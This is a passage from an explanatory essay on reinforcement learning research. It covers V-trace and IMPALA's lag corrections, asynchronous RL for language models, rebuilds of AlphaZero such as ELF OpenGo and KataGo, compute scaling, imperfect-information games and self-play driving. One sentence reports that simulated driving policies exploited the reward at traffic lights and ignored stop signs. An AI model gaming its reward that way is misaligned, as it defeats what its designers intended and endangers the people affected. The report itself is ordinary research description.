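To test V-trace, the team trained agents on five individual DMLab tasks with V-trace and three alternatives. One alternative had no correction, and another added a tiny constant, much like GA3C. The third, a *one-step* version, multiplied each action's advantage by its clipped ratio but left the critic's targets uncorrected. In the two-decision example, it would treat both actions exactly as V-trace does but train the critic towards 3 instead of 2.

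The team also ran each version with *replay*, drawing half of every batch at random from the last 10,000 stored sequences. This made the data much older. The table gives two scores for each version, first without replay and then with it. Each is an average over the best three of 24 combinations of settings:

| Task | V-trace | One-step correction | Small constant | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
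| Water maze | 46.8 / 47.1 | 51.8 / 54.7 | 44.2 / 30.4 | 40.3 / 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 / 35.8 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 29.1 / 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 / 34.5 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 5.0 / 2.8 |
| Finding a goal | 229.2 / 250.8 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 94.9 / 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 / 46.9 | 43.7 / 41.6 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 16.1 / 11.2 |

IMPALA clearly needed some correction. Without one, the agent scored 5.0 instead of 31.3 at laser tag and 94.9 instead of 229.2 at finding a goal. On the water maze and the keys-and-doors puzzle, scores fell by only about 12 to 14%. So an unmodified actor-critic rule would have worked tolerably on some tasks and failed on others, and the team probably could not have predicted which.

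The evidence for the full V-trace formula is weaker. Without replay, the one-step correction scored higher than V-trace on the water maze and the puzzle, practically the same at collecting fruit, and lower at laser tag and finding a goal. Espeholt and colleagues give no error ranges for these scores, so small differences may be noise. In IMPALA's normal operation, weighting each action by its ratio seems to have brought most of the benefit.

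V-trace handled older data much better. With replay, it led on four of the five tasks, and the one-step correction led on the water maze. V-trace was also the only version that improved on every task when the team added replay, while the uncorrected version got worse on every task. In another experiment, the team made the actors lag by more updates, and V-trace held up better than the small constant or no correction.

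Espeholt and colleagues call the lag without replay "negligible", which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the uncorrected agents at laser tag. Perhaps even a few updates can change a fast-moving policy a lot, or perhaps the ratios help in some other way, for example by damping updates for actions the policy has since abandoned. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

The team also compared IMPALA with batched A2C, which has no lag to correct. IMPALA scored higher on two of the five tasks, and batched A2C did as well or better on the other three. This again fits the view of V-trace as a repair, because V-trace let IMPALA process far more frames without learning much worse than a synchronous system. The team guessed that IMPALA may have scored higher on those two tasks because its batches were more varied, or because V-trace smooths its estimates much as GAE does.

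### What else raised the scores

The team did not test IMPALA without V-trace on DMLab-30, so the full benchmark can't measure what the correction contributed there. It does show the effects of the network, the tuning and the hardware:

| Agent | Score on DMLab-30 |
|---|---|
| A3C, deep network | 23.8% |
| IMPALA, shallow network | 37.1% |
| IMPALA, deep network | 46.5% |
| IMPALA, deep network, population-based tuning | 49.4% |
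| IMPALA, deep network, population-based tuning, eight learners | 49.1% |

The shallow network has two convolutional layers and 1.2 million parameters. The deep one has 15 convolutional layers and residual connections like those that helped AlphaGo Zero, but only 1.6 million parameters. Switching to the deep network added 9.4 points to IMPALA's score, so depth mattered much more than size. Even with the shallow network, IMPALA scored 13.3 points higher than A3C did with the deep one.

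With the deep network, IMPALA scored 22.7 points higher than A3C. That gap reflects V-trace and every other difference between the two systems, such as IMPALA's learning from large batches of whole sequences. In tests on individual tasks, IMPALA was also less sensitive than A3C to its settings, which helps when the same settings have to work for thirty tasks.

*Population-based training*, the automatic tuning that the specialists did not get, added 2.9 points. From time to time, it compares one of its 24 agents with another chosen at random. If the other's score is more than five percentage points higher, the agent copies the other's network and settings. Whether or not it copies them, each setting then has a one-in-three chance of being multiplied or divided by 1.2. The method can therefore adjust settings such as the learning rate during training.

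Using eight learner chips instead of one made training seven times faster but left the score about the same after the same number of frames. Even with one learner, IMPALA took only about 10 hours to reach the level that A3C approached after 7.5 days. Someone who attributes the results to compute could reply that the time saved would allow a longer run, but the team did not report one.

Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The best agent beat the human reference on three tasks, all involving language, but scored zero on two tasks modelled on psychology experiments, one on visual search and one on comparing items shown in sequence. Training on all tasks together improved scores on language and laser tag tasks but lowered them on others. On one outdoor map, the multi-task agent scored 12.2, while a specialist agent scored 34.7.

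The designers adjusted the rewards, but not separately for each task. On DMLab-30 they compressed every reward and weighted positive ones far more heavily than negative ones, so a reward of 1 became about 3.8 and a penalty of 1 about −0.23. This encourages an agent to keep taking risks. This human choice could affect the results, but it is much less specific than OpenAI's list of 21 rewards for Dota 2.

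On Atari, the team trained a separate agent for each game with both systems and both networks. The mean scores, where 100% is the human reference, allow a cleaner comparison:

| | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 285.9% | 503.6% |
| IMPALA | 466.4% | 957.6% |

The deep network multiplied A3C's score by about 1.8 and IMPALA's by about 2.1. Switching from A3C to IMPALA multiplied the score by 1.6 with the shallow network and by 1.9 with the deep one. So the network mattered at least as much as the rest of IMPALA, and A3C with the deep network beat IMPALA with the shallow one. The opposite was true on DMLab-30, so which mattered more depends on the benchmark.

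The comparison may slightly favor A3C, because the team tuned the settings for A3C with the shallow network on six games, then used them throughout. A few games with very high scores can also dominate a mean. The deep network raised IMPALA's score on *Q\*bert* from about 19,000 to 351,000 but lowered it slightly on *Krull*, and neither version scored any points on *Enduro*, *Freeway* or *Montezuma's Revenge*.

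### Correcting old data or keeping it fresh

OpenAI Five faced the same problem as IMPALA. A game could take up to two hours, so waiting for the newest network to finish its games would have allowed only one update every two hours (Berner et al.). OpenAI instead trained on data from a network no more than about one version behind the newest.

The two solutions overlap. IMPALA's actors also fetch new parameters often, once every 100 decisions. PPO multiplies the advantage by the same probability ratio as V-trace, and this corrects the policy update for small changes in the policy. But standard PPO does not correct the advantages themselves or the critic's targets, which come from the old policy's data. OpenAI could skip those corrections because its data was so fresh that the ratios stayed close to 1.

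A team that trains on fresh data can use a familiar update rule, but it needs enough machines to produce new games as fast as the learner uses them. Correcting old data relaxes this requirement but loses information. If the new policy is ten times less likely than the old one to take an action, V-trace gives that action a weight of 0.1, so the network learns little from a batch full of such actions.

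The experiments on reusing data show the difference most clearly. OpenAI Five learned about half as fast when it used each sample two or three times, while V-trace agents improved on all five DMLab tasks when half of each batch was stored data. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI measured the speed of early learning on one enormous game and DeepMind measured final scores on small tasks. Nobody has published a run of OpenAI Five with V-trace, so we don't know whether the correction would have let OpenAI use less hardware.

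### What became of V-trace

IMPALA's design spread quickly. Samsami and Alimadad (2020), in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe SEED RL, a successor that Espeholt and others developed to fix some of IMPALA's drawbacks, including its use of CPUs to run the actors' networks. By 2021, IMPALA's training method was available in TorchBeast, a free software package. George (2021), in the master's thesis *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, used it to train agents on Atari games with V-trace, changing the network but not the learning rule. Like the IMPALA team, George compared a residual network with a plain convolutional one.

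Not every later agent adopted V-trace. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020), which outperformed the human benchmark on Atari, uses Retrace. It learns a value for each action, so it did not need V-trace, the version of Retrace for state values.

Policy lag became a problem again when companies began training language models with RL. A model may write thousands of words and use several tools before it gets a reward, and waiting for the slowest answer leaves expensive chips idle. In *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an update on mathematics problems took 411 seconds with synchronous PPO and 237 seconds when generation and training ran at the same time. The asynchronous version has to learn from answers written by an older version of the model, just as IMPALA had to learn from experience generated by an older policy.

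Many of the new remedies use the same ratio. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a training system that multiplies the policy's update by a clipped ratio, with the same trade-off as for V-trace's ρ, in which a higher ceiling reduces the error but adds noise. It also argues that PPO's clipping has a subtly different purpose and is not designed for asynchronous training.

This noise can become severe when the data is very old. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few answers then dominate each update. They measure this with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. If nine answers have weight 0.1 and a tenth has weight 10, the effective sample size is only 1.2. Clipping the largest weight to 1, as V-trace would, raises it to 3.3. Huang and colleagues instead lower the learning rate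 when the effective sample size falls, and report stable training with data up to 128 updates old.

*AcceRL* (2026), a paper on training models that control robots, warns that PPO's hard clipping removes the learning signal from very old data altogether. Its training system instead uses a softer weight and recalculates the critic's estimates with the current network.

Some teams limit how outdated their data can get and also correct for the remaining mismatch. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) describes a system that lets the model generating answers lag by at most two updates and also calculates importance ratios. It caps the logarithm of each ratio at 10, which allows ratios of up to about 22,000. This cap prevents numerical errors but, unlike V-trace's ceiling of 1, does little to reduce noise.

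All these corrections depend on how likely the old model was to choose each word. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that when different machines run different versions of the model, the version needed for a clean correction may be missing, which makes the ratio of new to old probabilities ambiguous. IMPALA avoided this by having each actor send its probabilities with the data.

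V-trace itself survives as a component and as a baseline. *Align and Filter* (2026) uses it to re-estimate advantages for the current policy once, then optimizes the policy repeatedly on that basis. Hu and colleagues compared it with newer methods on two small language models, one solving mathematics problems with tools and the other answering questions with a search engine:

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
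|---|---|---|
| PPO without explicit correction for lag | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| AReaL, a recent asynchronous system | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC without corrected targets and advantages | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| COPC | 50.29 | 44.57 |

Averaged over several test sets, V-trace's scores were slightly better than PPO's but well behind those of the newer methods. Hu and colleagues developed COPC themselves, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune the baselines.

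Hu and colleagues' diagnosis nevertheless supports the idea behind V-trace. They argue that many recent methods correct only the policy's update and leave the advantages based on what the older model went on to write. V-trace corrected both in 2018. When the researchers switched off their own correction of targets and advantages, accuracy fell by 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search.

Unlike V-trace, COPC corrects the targets with a ratio limited from below as well as above, and it does not multiply the ratios of successive words. The two-sided limit keeps the critic closer to the old policy. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, for example, the corridor agent's critic would learn the value of stepping right 60% of the time, compared with 71% under V-trace.

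The multiplication may limit V-trace's performance on long answers. Because no factor can exceed 1, the product can only shrink. If 500 words in an answer had a ratio of 0.99 and the rest had a ratio of 1 or more, an error at the end would reach the first word with less than 1% of its weight. IMPALA's sequences were only 100 decisions long, so the same ratios would have reduced the weight much less. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

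## What later experiments show about compute and method

V-trace is a short formula, so other teams could test it on small problems. AlphaGo Zero was harder to check because DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained networks, and training such a program took days on thousands of chips. Outside teams had to rebuild it before they could find out how much of that compute it needed.

### Rebuilding AlphaZero

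*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, which played 20 million games against itself in 16 days, using 2,000 graphics chips to play and eight to train the network. An earlier prototype beat four professionals from the world's top 30 by 20 games to 0, taking about 50 seconds a move while the humans had no time limit. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. The team could not have repeated the prototype's training because they had changed the code during it, much as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five.

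ELF OpenGo kept AlphaZero's learning rule and trained on a similar scale. Its success is good evidence that DeepMind's published method works without any undisclosed technique. But the papers left out some details, such as the value of the constant c, which sets how much the search explores. In the example with three candidate moves, the next simulation goes to the side move if c = 1, the corner if c = 0.2 and the centre if c = 2. The Facebook team tried several values in shortened training runs and got the best results with 1.5.

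Another missing constant was the *virtual loss*. When several threads search the same tree, each one temporarily records losses for the move it is exploring, so that the others search different moves. The team settled on one loss per thread. A version that used 0.1 won 22% of its games against the default, a deficit of about 220 Elo points, and a version that used 5 won 30%.

Training could also go wrong in ways the papers did not mention. At one point the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the games became less varied, which could have made the error worse. The team fixed this by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. They also played about 13 games for every training batch and found that learning suffered when the ratio fell well below ten, probably because the network overfitted. Reusing data also hurt learning in OpenAI's Dota 2 work,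 although AlphaGo Zero worked with seven games per batch.

The team also compared DeepMind's two training procedures on the same hardware. They trained a small network for 12 hours with each, and the one trained with AlphaZero's procedure won 100–0. Tian and colleagues attribute this to throughput. In AlphaGo Zero's procedure, the machines that play games stop and discard unfinished games whenever a new network takes over, while in AlphaZero's they keep playing. Dropping the 55% test probably helped in this experiment mainly by keeping the chips busy, though it also looks like a simplification of the algorithm. The result might be less lopsided on DeepMind's faster chips.

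Doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 Elo points even for the finished network. The player with twice as many simulations won 80–90% of games as White but only 55–75% as Black, and hardly more than half as Black at the highest simulation counts. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, doubling the simulations of a search without a network added only about 42 points. The games differ, but the contrast suggests that extra compute improves search more when a good network guides it.

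Even after all this training, ELF OpenGo never fully mastered *ladders*, forced sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. It learned them slowly, whereas human beginners learn to read them after a few examples. The team suspected that convolutional networks are poorly suited to the pattern and memorize particular cases instead.

### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street studied how much less compute the same kind of training could use. His program KataGo also started from random play and used no human games, and it surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on about 27 graphics chips. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) puts this at 1.4 chip-years, about a fiftieth of the 74 used for ELF OpenGo.

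Most of his changes keep the loop between network and search but get more out of each game. AlphaZero searches every move equally hard, which produces good targets for the network's move probabilities, but each game gives only one result to learn the value estimate from. In one of his changes, KataGo searched a random quarter of its moves with 600 simulations and the rest with 100, and trained only on that quarter. With the compute needed for one game at 600 simulations per move, it could play about 2.7 games and still get two-thirds as many fully searched positions.

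Wu measured each main improvement by removing it and training for about two days. The table gives the factor by which training slowed down:

| Improvement | Specific to Go? | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing short and long searches | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the targets | No | 1.25 |
| Letting every part of the network see a summary of the whole board | No | 1.60 |
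| Also predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the score and the owner of each point | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and two rules for ending games | Yes | 1.55 |

The general improvements multiply to a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to 2.6, or about 9.1 together. That leaves a factor of 5.5 of the fifty-fold reduction in compute to explain. Wu suspects that the two-day tests underestimate some improvements, whose effects were still growing when he stopped, and attributes part of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. Network size may also matter. KataGo began with a small network that needed about 1/24 as much compute per evaluation as the final one, and grew it in stages over the first week, while ELF OpenGo used the full size from the start.

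The Go-specific inputs include liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones) and ladders, the pattern ELF OpenGo never mastered. The 1.55-fold gain from these inputs supports Marcus's argument that built-in knowledge still helps, but it is a small part of the total gain, and Wu's general improvements contributed more.

KataGo's prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game is harder to classify as general or specific to Go. Wu lists it as specific to Go but draws a wider lesson from it. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the program misjudged, whereas an ownership map does. OpenAI gave its Dota agent similarly detailed feedback through extra rewards. KataGo gets it from extra predictions, which can't lead it to pursue the wrong reward.

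A 50-fold reduction in compute equals 5.6 doublings, or about 19 months of growth at the pace of OpenAI's "AI and compute" chart. Later developers used the saved compute for more training. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks were stronger than the original and had used over 15,000 chip-days, about 29 times as many as the original.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training with limited compute, took several ideas from KataGo and cautions that their usefulness depends on the game. For example, a method that divides compute well between long games and carefully searched positions in Go may divide it badly in chess.

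### How skill grows with compute

Comparisons like Wu's measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of skill. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI named this approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By this measure, Rerun cut the compute needed for Dota 2 at least fivefold within months, without a new learning rule. In Go, most of the measured reduction came from changes to what the network predicts, how it is built and how search is allocated.

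Andy Jones ran the opposite experiment in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), fixing the method and varying the compute. Jones trained AlphaZero to play Hex on boards of different sizes. Skill rose smoothly with compute, and Jones could calculate the compute needed from the board size and the desired level of play.

Jones offers a simple model of why. Each agent behaves as if it drew strategies at random from the same source, in numbers proportional to its compute, and the agent with the best strategy wins. An agent with twice its opponent's compute would then win two-thirds of games, and one with ten times as much would win 91%. The real curve for Hex seems somewhat steeper. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, estimates from Jones's data that strength grows roughly as compute to the power 1.3,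 so an agent with twice the compute would win about 71% of games.

Jones also found that compute used for training and for search during a game can replace each other at a predictable rate. This surprised him because search during a game takes so much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to improve the move in the current position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might meet.

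This is some of the cleanest evidence that more compute alone makes an agent stronger, because everything else stayed the same. However, it comes from small boards and a game with very simple rules, and the method that scaled smoothly was AlphaZero's, which uses search. KataGo's efficiency improvements would produce a stronger agent with the same compute.

### Ordinary learning rules and hidden information

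None of these experiments tests whether an ordinary learning rule would do well in a new game. Tencent's *Honor of Kings* agents are the most similar to OpenAI Five, but they don't answer this question because Tencent also added new training techniques. Games with hidden information are a better test because many researchers thought ordinary self-play could not work in them.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difficulty with self-play. Suppose both copies of an agent play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper wins 0.25 points a game on average, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25, so a policy-gradient update makes paper more likely. Once both copies play too much paper, scissors becomes the best move, and the agent can keep cycling through the three moves forever. The only policy that no opponent can beat on average is to play each move a third of the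 time.

Researchers measure how safe a policy is by its *exploitability*, the average winnings of an opponent who knows the policy and responds perfectly. Exploitability is 0.25 in this example, but would be 1 for an agent that always plays rock and 0 for the balanced policy. To reduce it, researchers had developed special algorithms that train against averages or populations of past opponents, or that track regret for moves not taken.

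Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier studies had tuned the ordinary methods badly. They compared four special algorithms with three general policy-gradient methods, including PPO, on five games, one of which was a version of tic-tac-toe where players cannot see each other's marks. They tuned each algorithm by trying 50 combinations of settings, running each combination three times per game. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times, for 7,000 runs in all.

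The general methods did best and were roughly equal to one another. Two of the special algorithms were mostly uncompetitive, and the other two matched the general methods only occasionally. The general methods used a stronger entropy bonus than is usual for single-player tasks. This makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, where encouraging unpredictable play counteracts the tendency to cycle between strategies.

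In this study, the learning rule was old, every algorithm got the same compute, and the only real change was in the settings. That makes it good evidence that PPO had been underrated. Rudolph and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only the original version of some special algorithms, and every run stopped after 10 million steps while the algorithms were still improving. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, also helped develop one of the three general methods, though PPO did about as well as that method.

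Some theory now supports the result. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) that one policy-gradient method approaches an equilibrium in self-play if it includes a term like the entropy bonus. The term shifts the equilibrium slightly, so researchers who want strong play have to weaken the term during training.

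### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a much larger test, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows over 10^33 configurations. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game in 2022 with "a novel approach" (DeepMind, 2022) based on game theory, and reached the top three on a large online platform. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer expected it to do very well at the World Championship too. At the 2023 championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of its wins were against weaker players.

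Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a stronger program, Ataraxos, on 16 graphics chips in a week for less than $8,000. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The team estimates that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, although this relies on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long training took. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

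Ataraxos used about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash, so faster chips and software explain only part of the saving. Sokota and colleagues mainly credit how they coordinated two settings, the size of the program's updates and the strength of a pull towards random play. Both start high and shrink together during training. When the pull weakened too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable and stopped learning. When it weakened too slowly, the program never reached its full strength.

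The learning rule combines this schedule with PPO's clipping and a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data. Training uses only moves whose estimated advantage is large, whether positive or negative. Leaving out the other moves made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to the team's surprise, made the program stronger.

Ataraxos also searches before it moves. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 continuations, then makes one more learning update for the current decision only. Search added about 123 Elo points, enough to win roughly two-thirds of games against the version without it, and used about 300 times as much compute per move. The team notes that ratings in Stratego tend to understate differences in skill, but search still seems to have mattered far less than it did for AlphaGo Zero. In a smaller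 variant of the game, the network without search narrowly beat Niemeijer over 50 games.

Accounts again differ on whether this is an ordinary method. Its developers say they had to develop new techniques because established ones fail when a game hides so much information. The developers of another game program describe it as a single policy-gradient learner with a regularizer, and cite it as evidence that simple methods scale. Both descriptions are fair. Its update rule belongs to PPO's family, but a team that had run PPO with its usual settings would probably have failed.

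In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play *Generals.io*, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid under a fog of war and try to capture each other's base. They set out to remove the extra techniques that earlier projects had needed, including OpenAI Five's shaped rewards and its pool of past opponents. Their agent used PPO, played only against its current self, and received a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public ladder.

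The win-only reward did better here than in either of OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments, but Straka and colleagues still helped the agent find its first wins. In a normal game the two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent moving at random almost never captures one, so it learns nothing. They therefore started training with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the distance in five stages. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of its games against a random player.

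The agent got help through its starting positions instead of its reward, which is arguably safer because it does not change the goal. Its input also includes some hand-made memory, such as where it last saw the enemy's base. Games last at most 2,048 turns, about a tenth of the number of decisions in a Dota 2 match, and the network has 15 million parameters, a tenth as many as OpenAI Five's. The result shows that PPO can work without shaped rewards in a moderately long game, but not that it can in one as long as Dota 2.

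### Self-play on the road

Outside games, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the policy controlled all the traffic (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres without seeing any human driving data, then beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. They report that it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents in simulation.

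A machine with eight graphics chips simulated 42 years of driving per hour, or about 1,000 years a day. That is four times OpenAI Five's rate with a tiny fraction of the hardware, although a car is much easier to simulate than a Dota 2 match. The learning rule was a version of PPO that discards decisions with small estimated advantages, the same filter that Sokota's team later used for Stratego. So an existing rule, a fast simulator and an enormous amount of experience produced a strong result, as Altman had predicted in 2018.

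Later work has shown how much also depended on the design of the simulated traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies with PPO for 100 billion steps, with both a simple reward and a more detailed one, and tested them among copies of themselves and among cars that follow fixed rules. Extra training did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic, and the paper concludes that scaling RL alone is "not enough". It attributes Gigaflow's wider competence to *reward conditioning*, which gives drivers different reward weights so that the policy meets many styles of driving. OpenAI's random variation of the heroes' properties served a similar purpose.

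Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on the map of a real city but used a different type of network. Their policies fell short of Gigaflow on two benchmarks. They found that this was partly because the policies exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A driver that learns only from a reward will ignore any rule that the reward leaves out, unless breaking it leads to collisions. Some teams now fill these gaps with human examples. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of human data.

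The interface matters here too, as it did in Dota 2. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move according to the same physical model, so the 17.5 years between incidents may not carry over to a real street. A policy for a real car also has to work from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that performance on this harder task kept improving with more experience, but it used self-play DAgger, which needs far fewer samples than applying self-play RL directly to images. DAgger is a form of imitation learning in which a student learns to copy an expert's decisions in the situations the student gets itself into.

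### Learning rules that a machine discovered

Researchers at DeepMind had a machine search for a better learning rule, to test whether one would be worth much given how well ordinary rules do with the right settings. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) still called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas like the value function. In *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported a discovered rule that outperformed many hand-written ones.

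Their method replaces the formula with a neural network, the *meta-network*, which determines how an agent should change after each batch of experience. It starts out random, so agents learn nothing useful at first. Hundreds of agents train in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The system then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance and adjusts the meta-network to improve it. Afterward, the meta-network stays fixed, and researchers can use it to train new agents as they would use PPO.

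Each agent also makes predictions with no fixed meaning, and the meta-network sets the targets for them. The team did not tell the agents to learn a value function. In the finished rule, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards or how unpredictable the policy was about to become.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on other benchmarks that they had not used to discover it. These included DMLab-30, the tasks on which DeepMind had tested IMPALA. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, using a larger set of environments that included DMLab-30. They report that, across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or came close. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used to find them.

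This is the most direct evidence that a better learning rule still helps, because the rule is what changed. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a *Nature* paper on a general algorithm called Dreamer, also supports this. It calls PPO a standard algorithm but notes that researchers often get higher performance from specialized ones, and that tuning those for a new kind of task takes a lot of expertise and compute. In hidden-information games, however, Rudolph's team found that PPO beat the specialized algorithms. So the value of a specialized rule seems to depend on the type of task and on how carefully researchers tune the algorithms they compare it with.

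The benchmarks for the discovered rules were single-agent video games and puzzles, without the self-play used to train AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, so they give little idea of how much a better rule would have saved either team. It is also unclear whether this is the best way to find a better rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between discovery methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

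Oh's team also found that the rules improved as more environments, more varied environments and more experience were used to discover them. Much of the project's compute went into producing the learning rule, before anyone used it to train a new agent.
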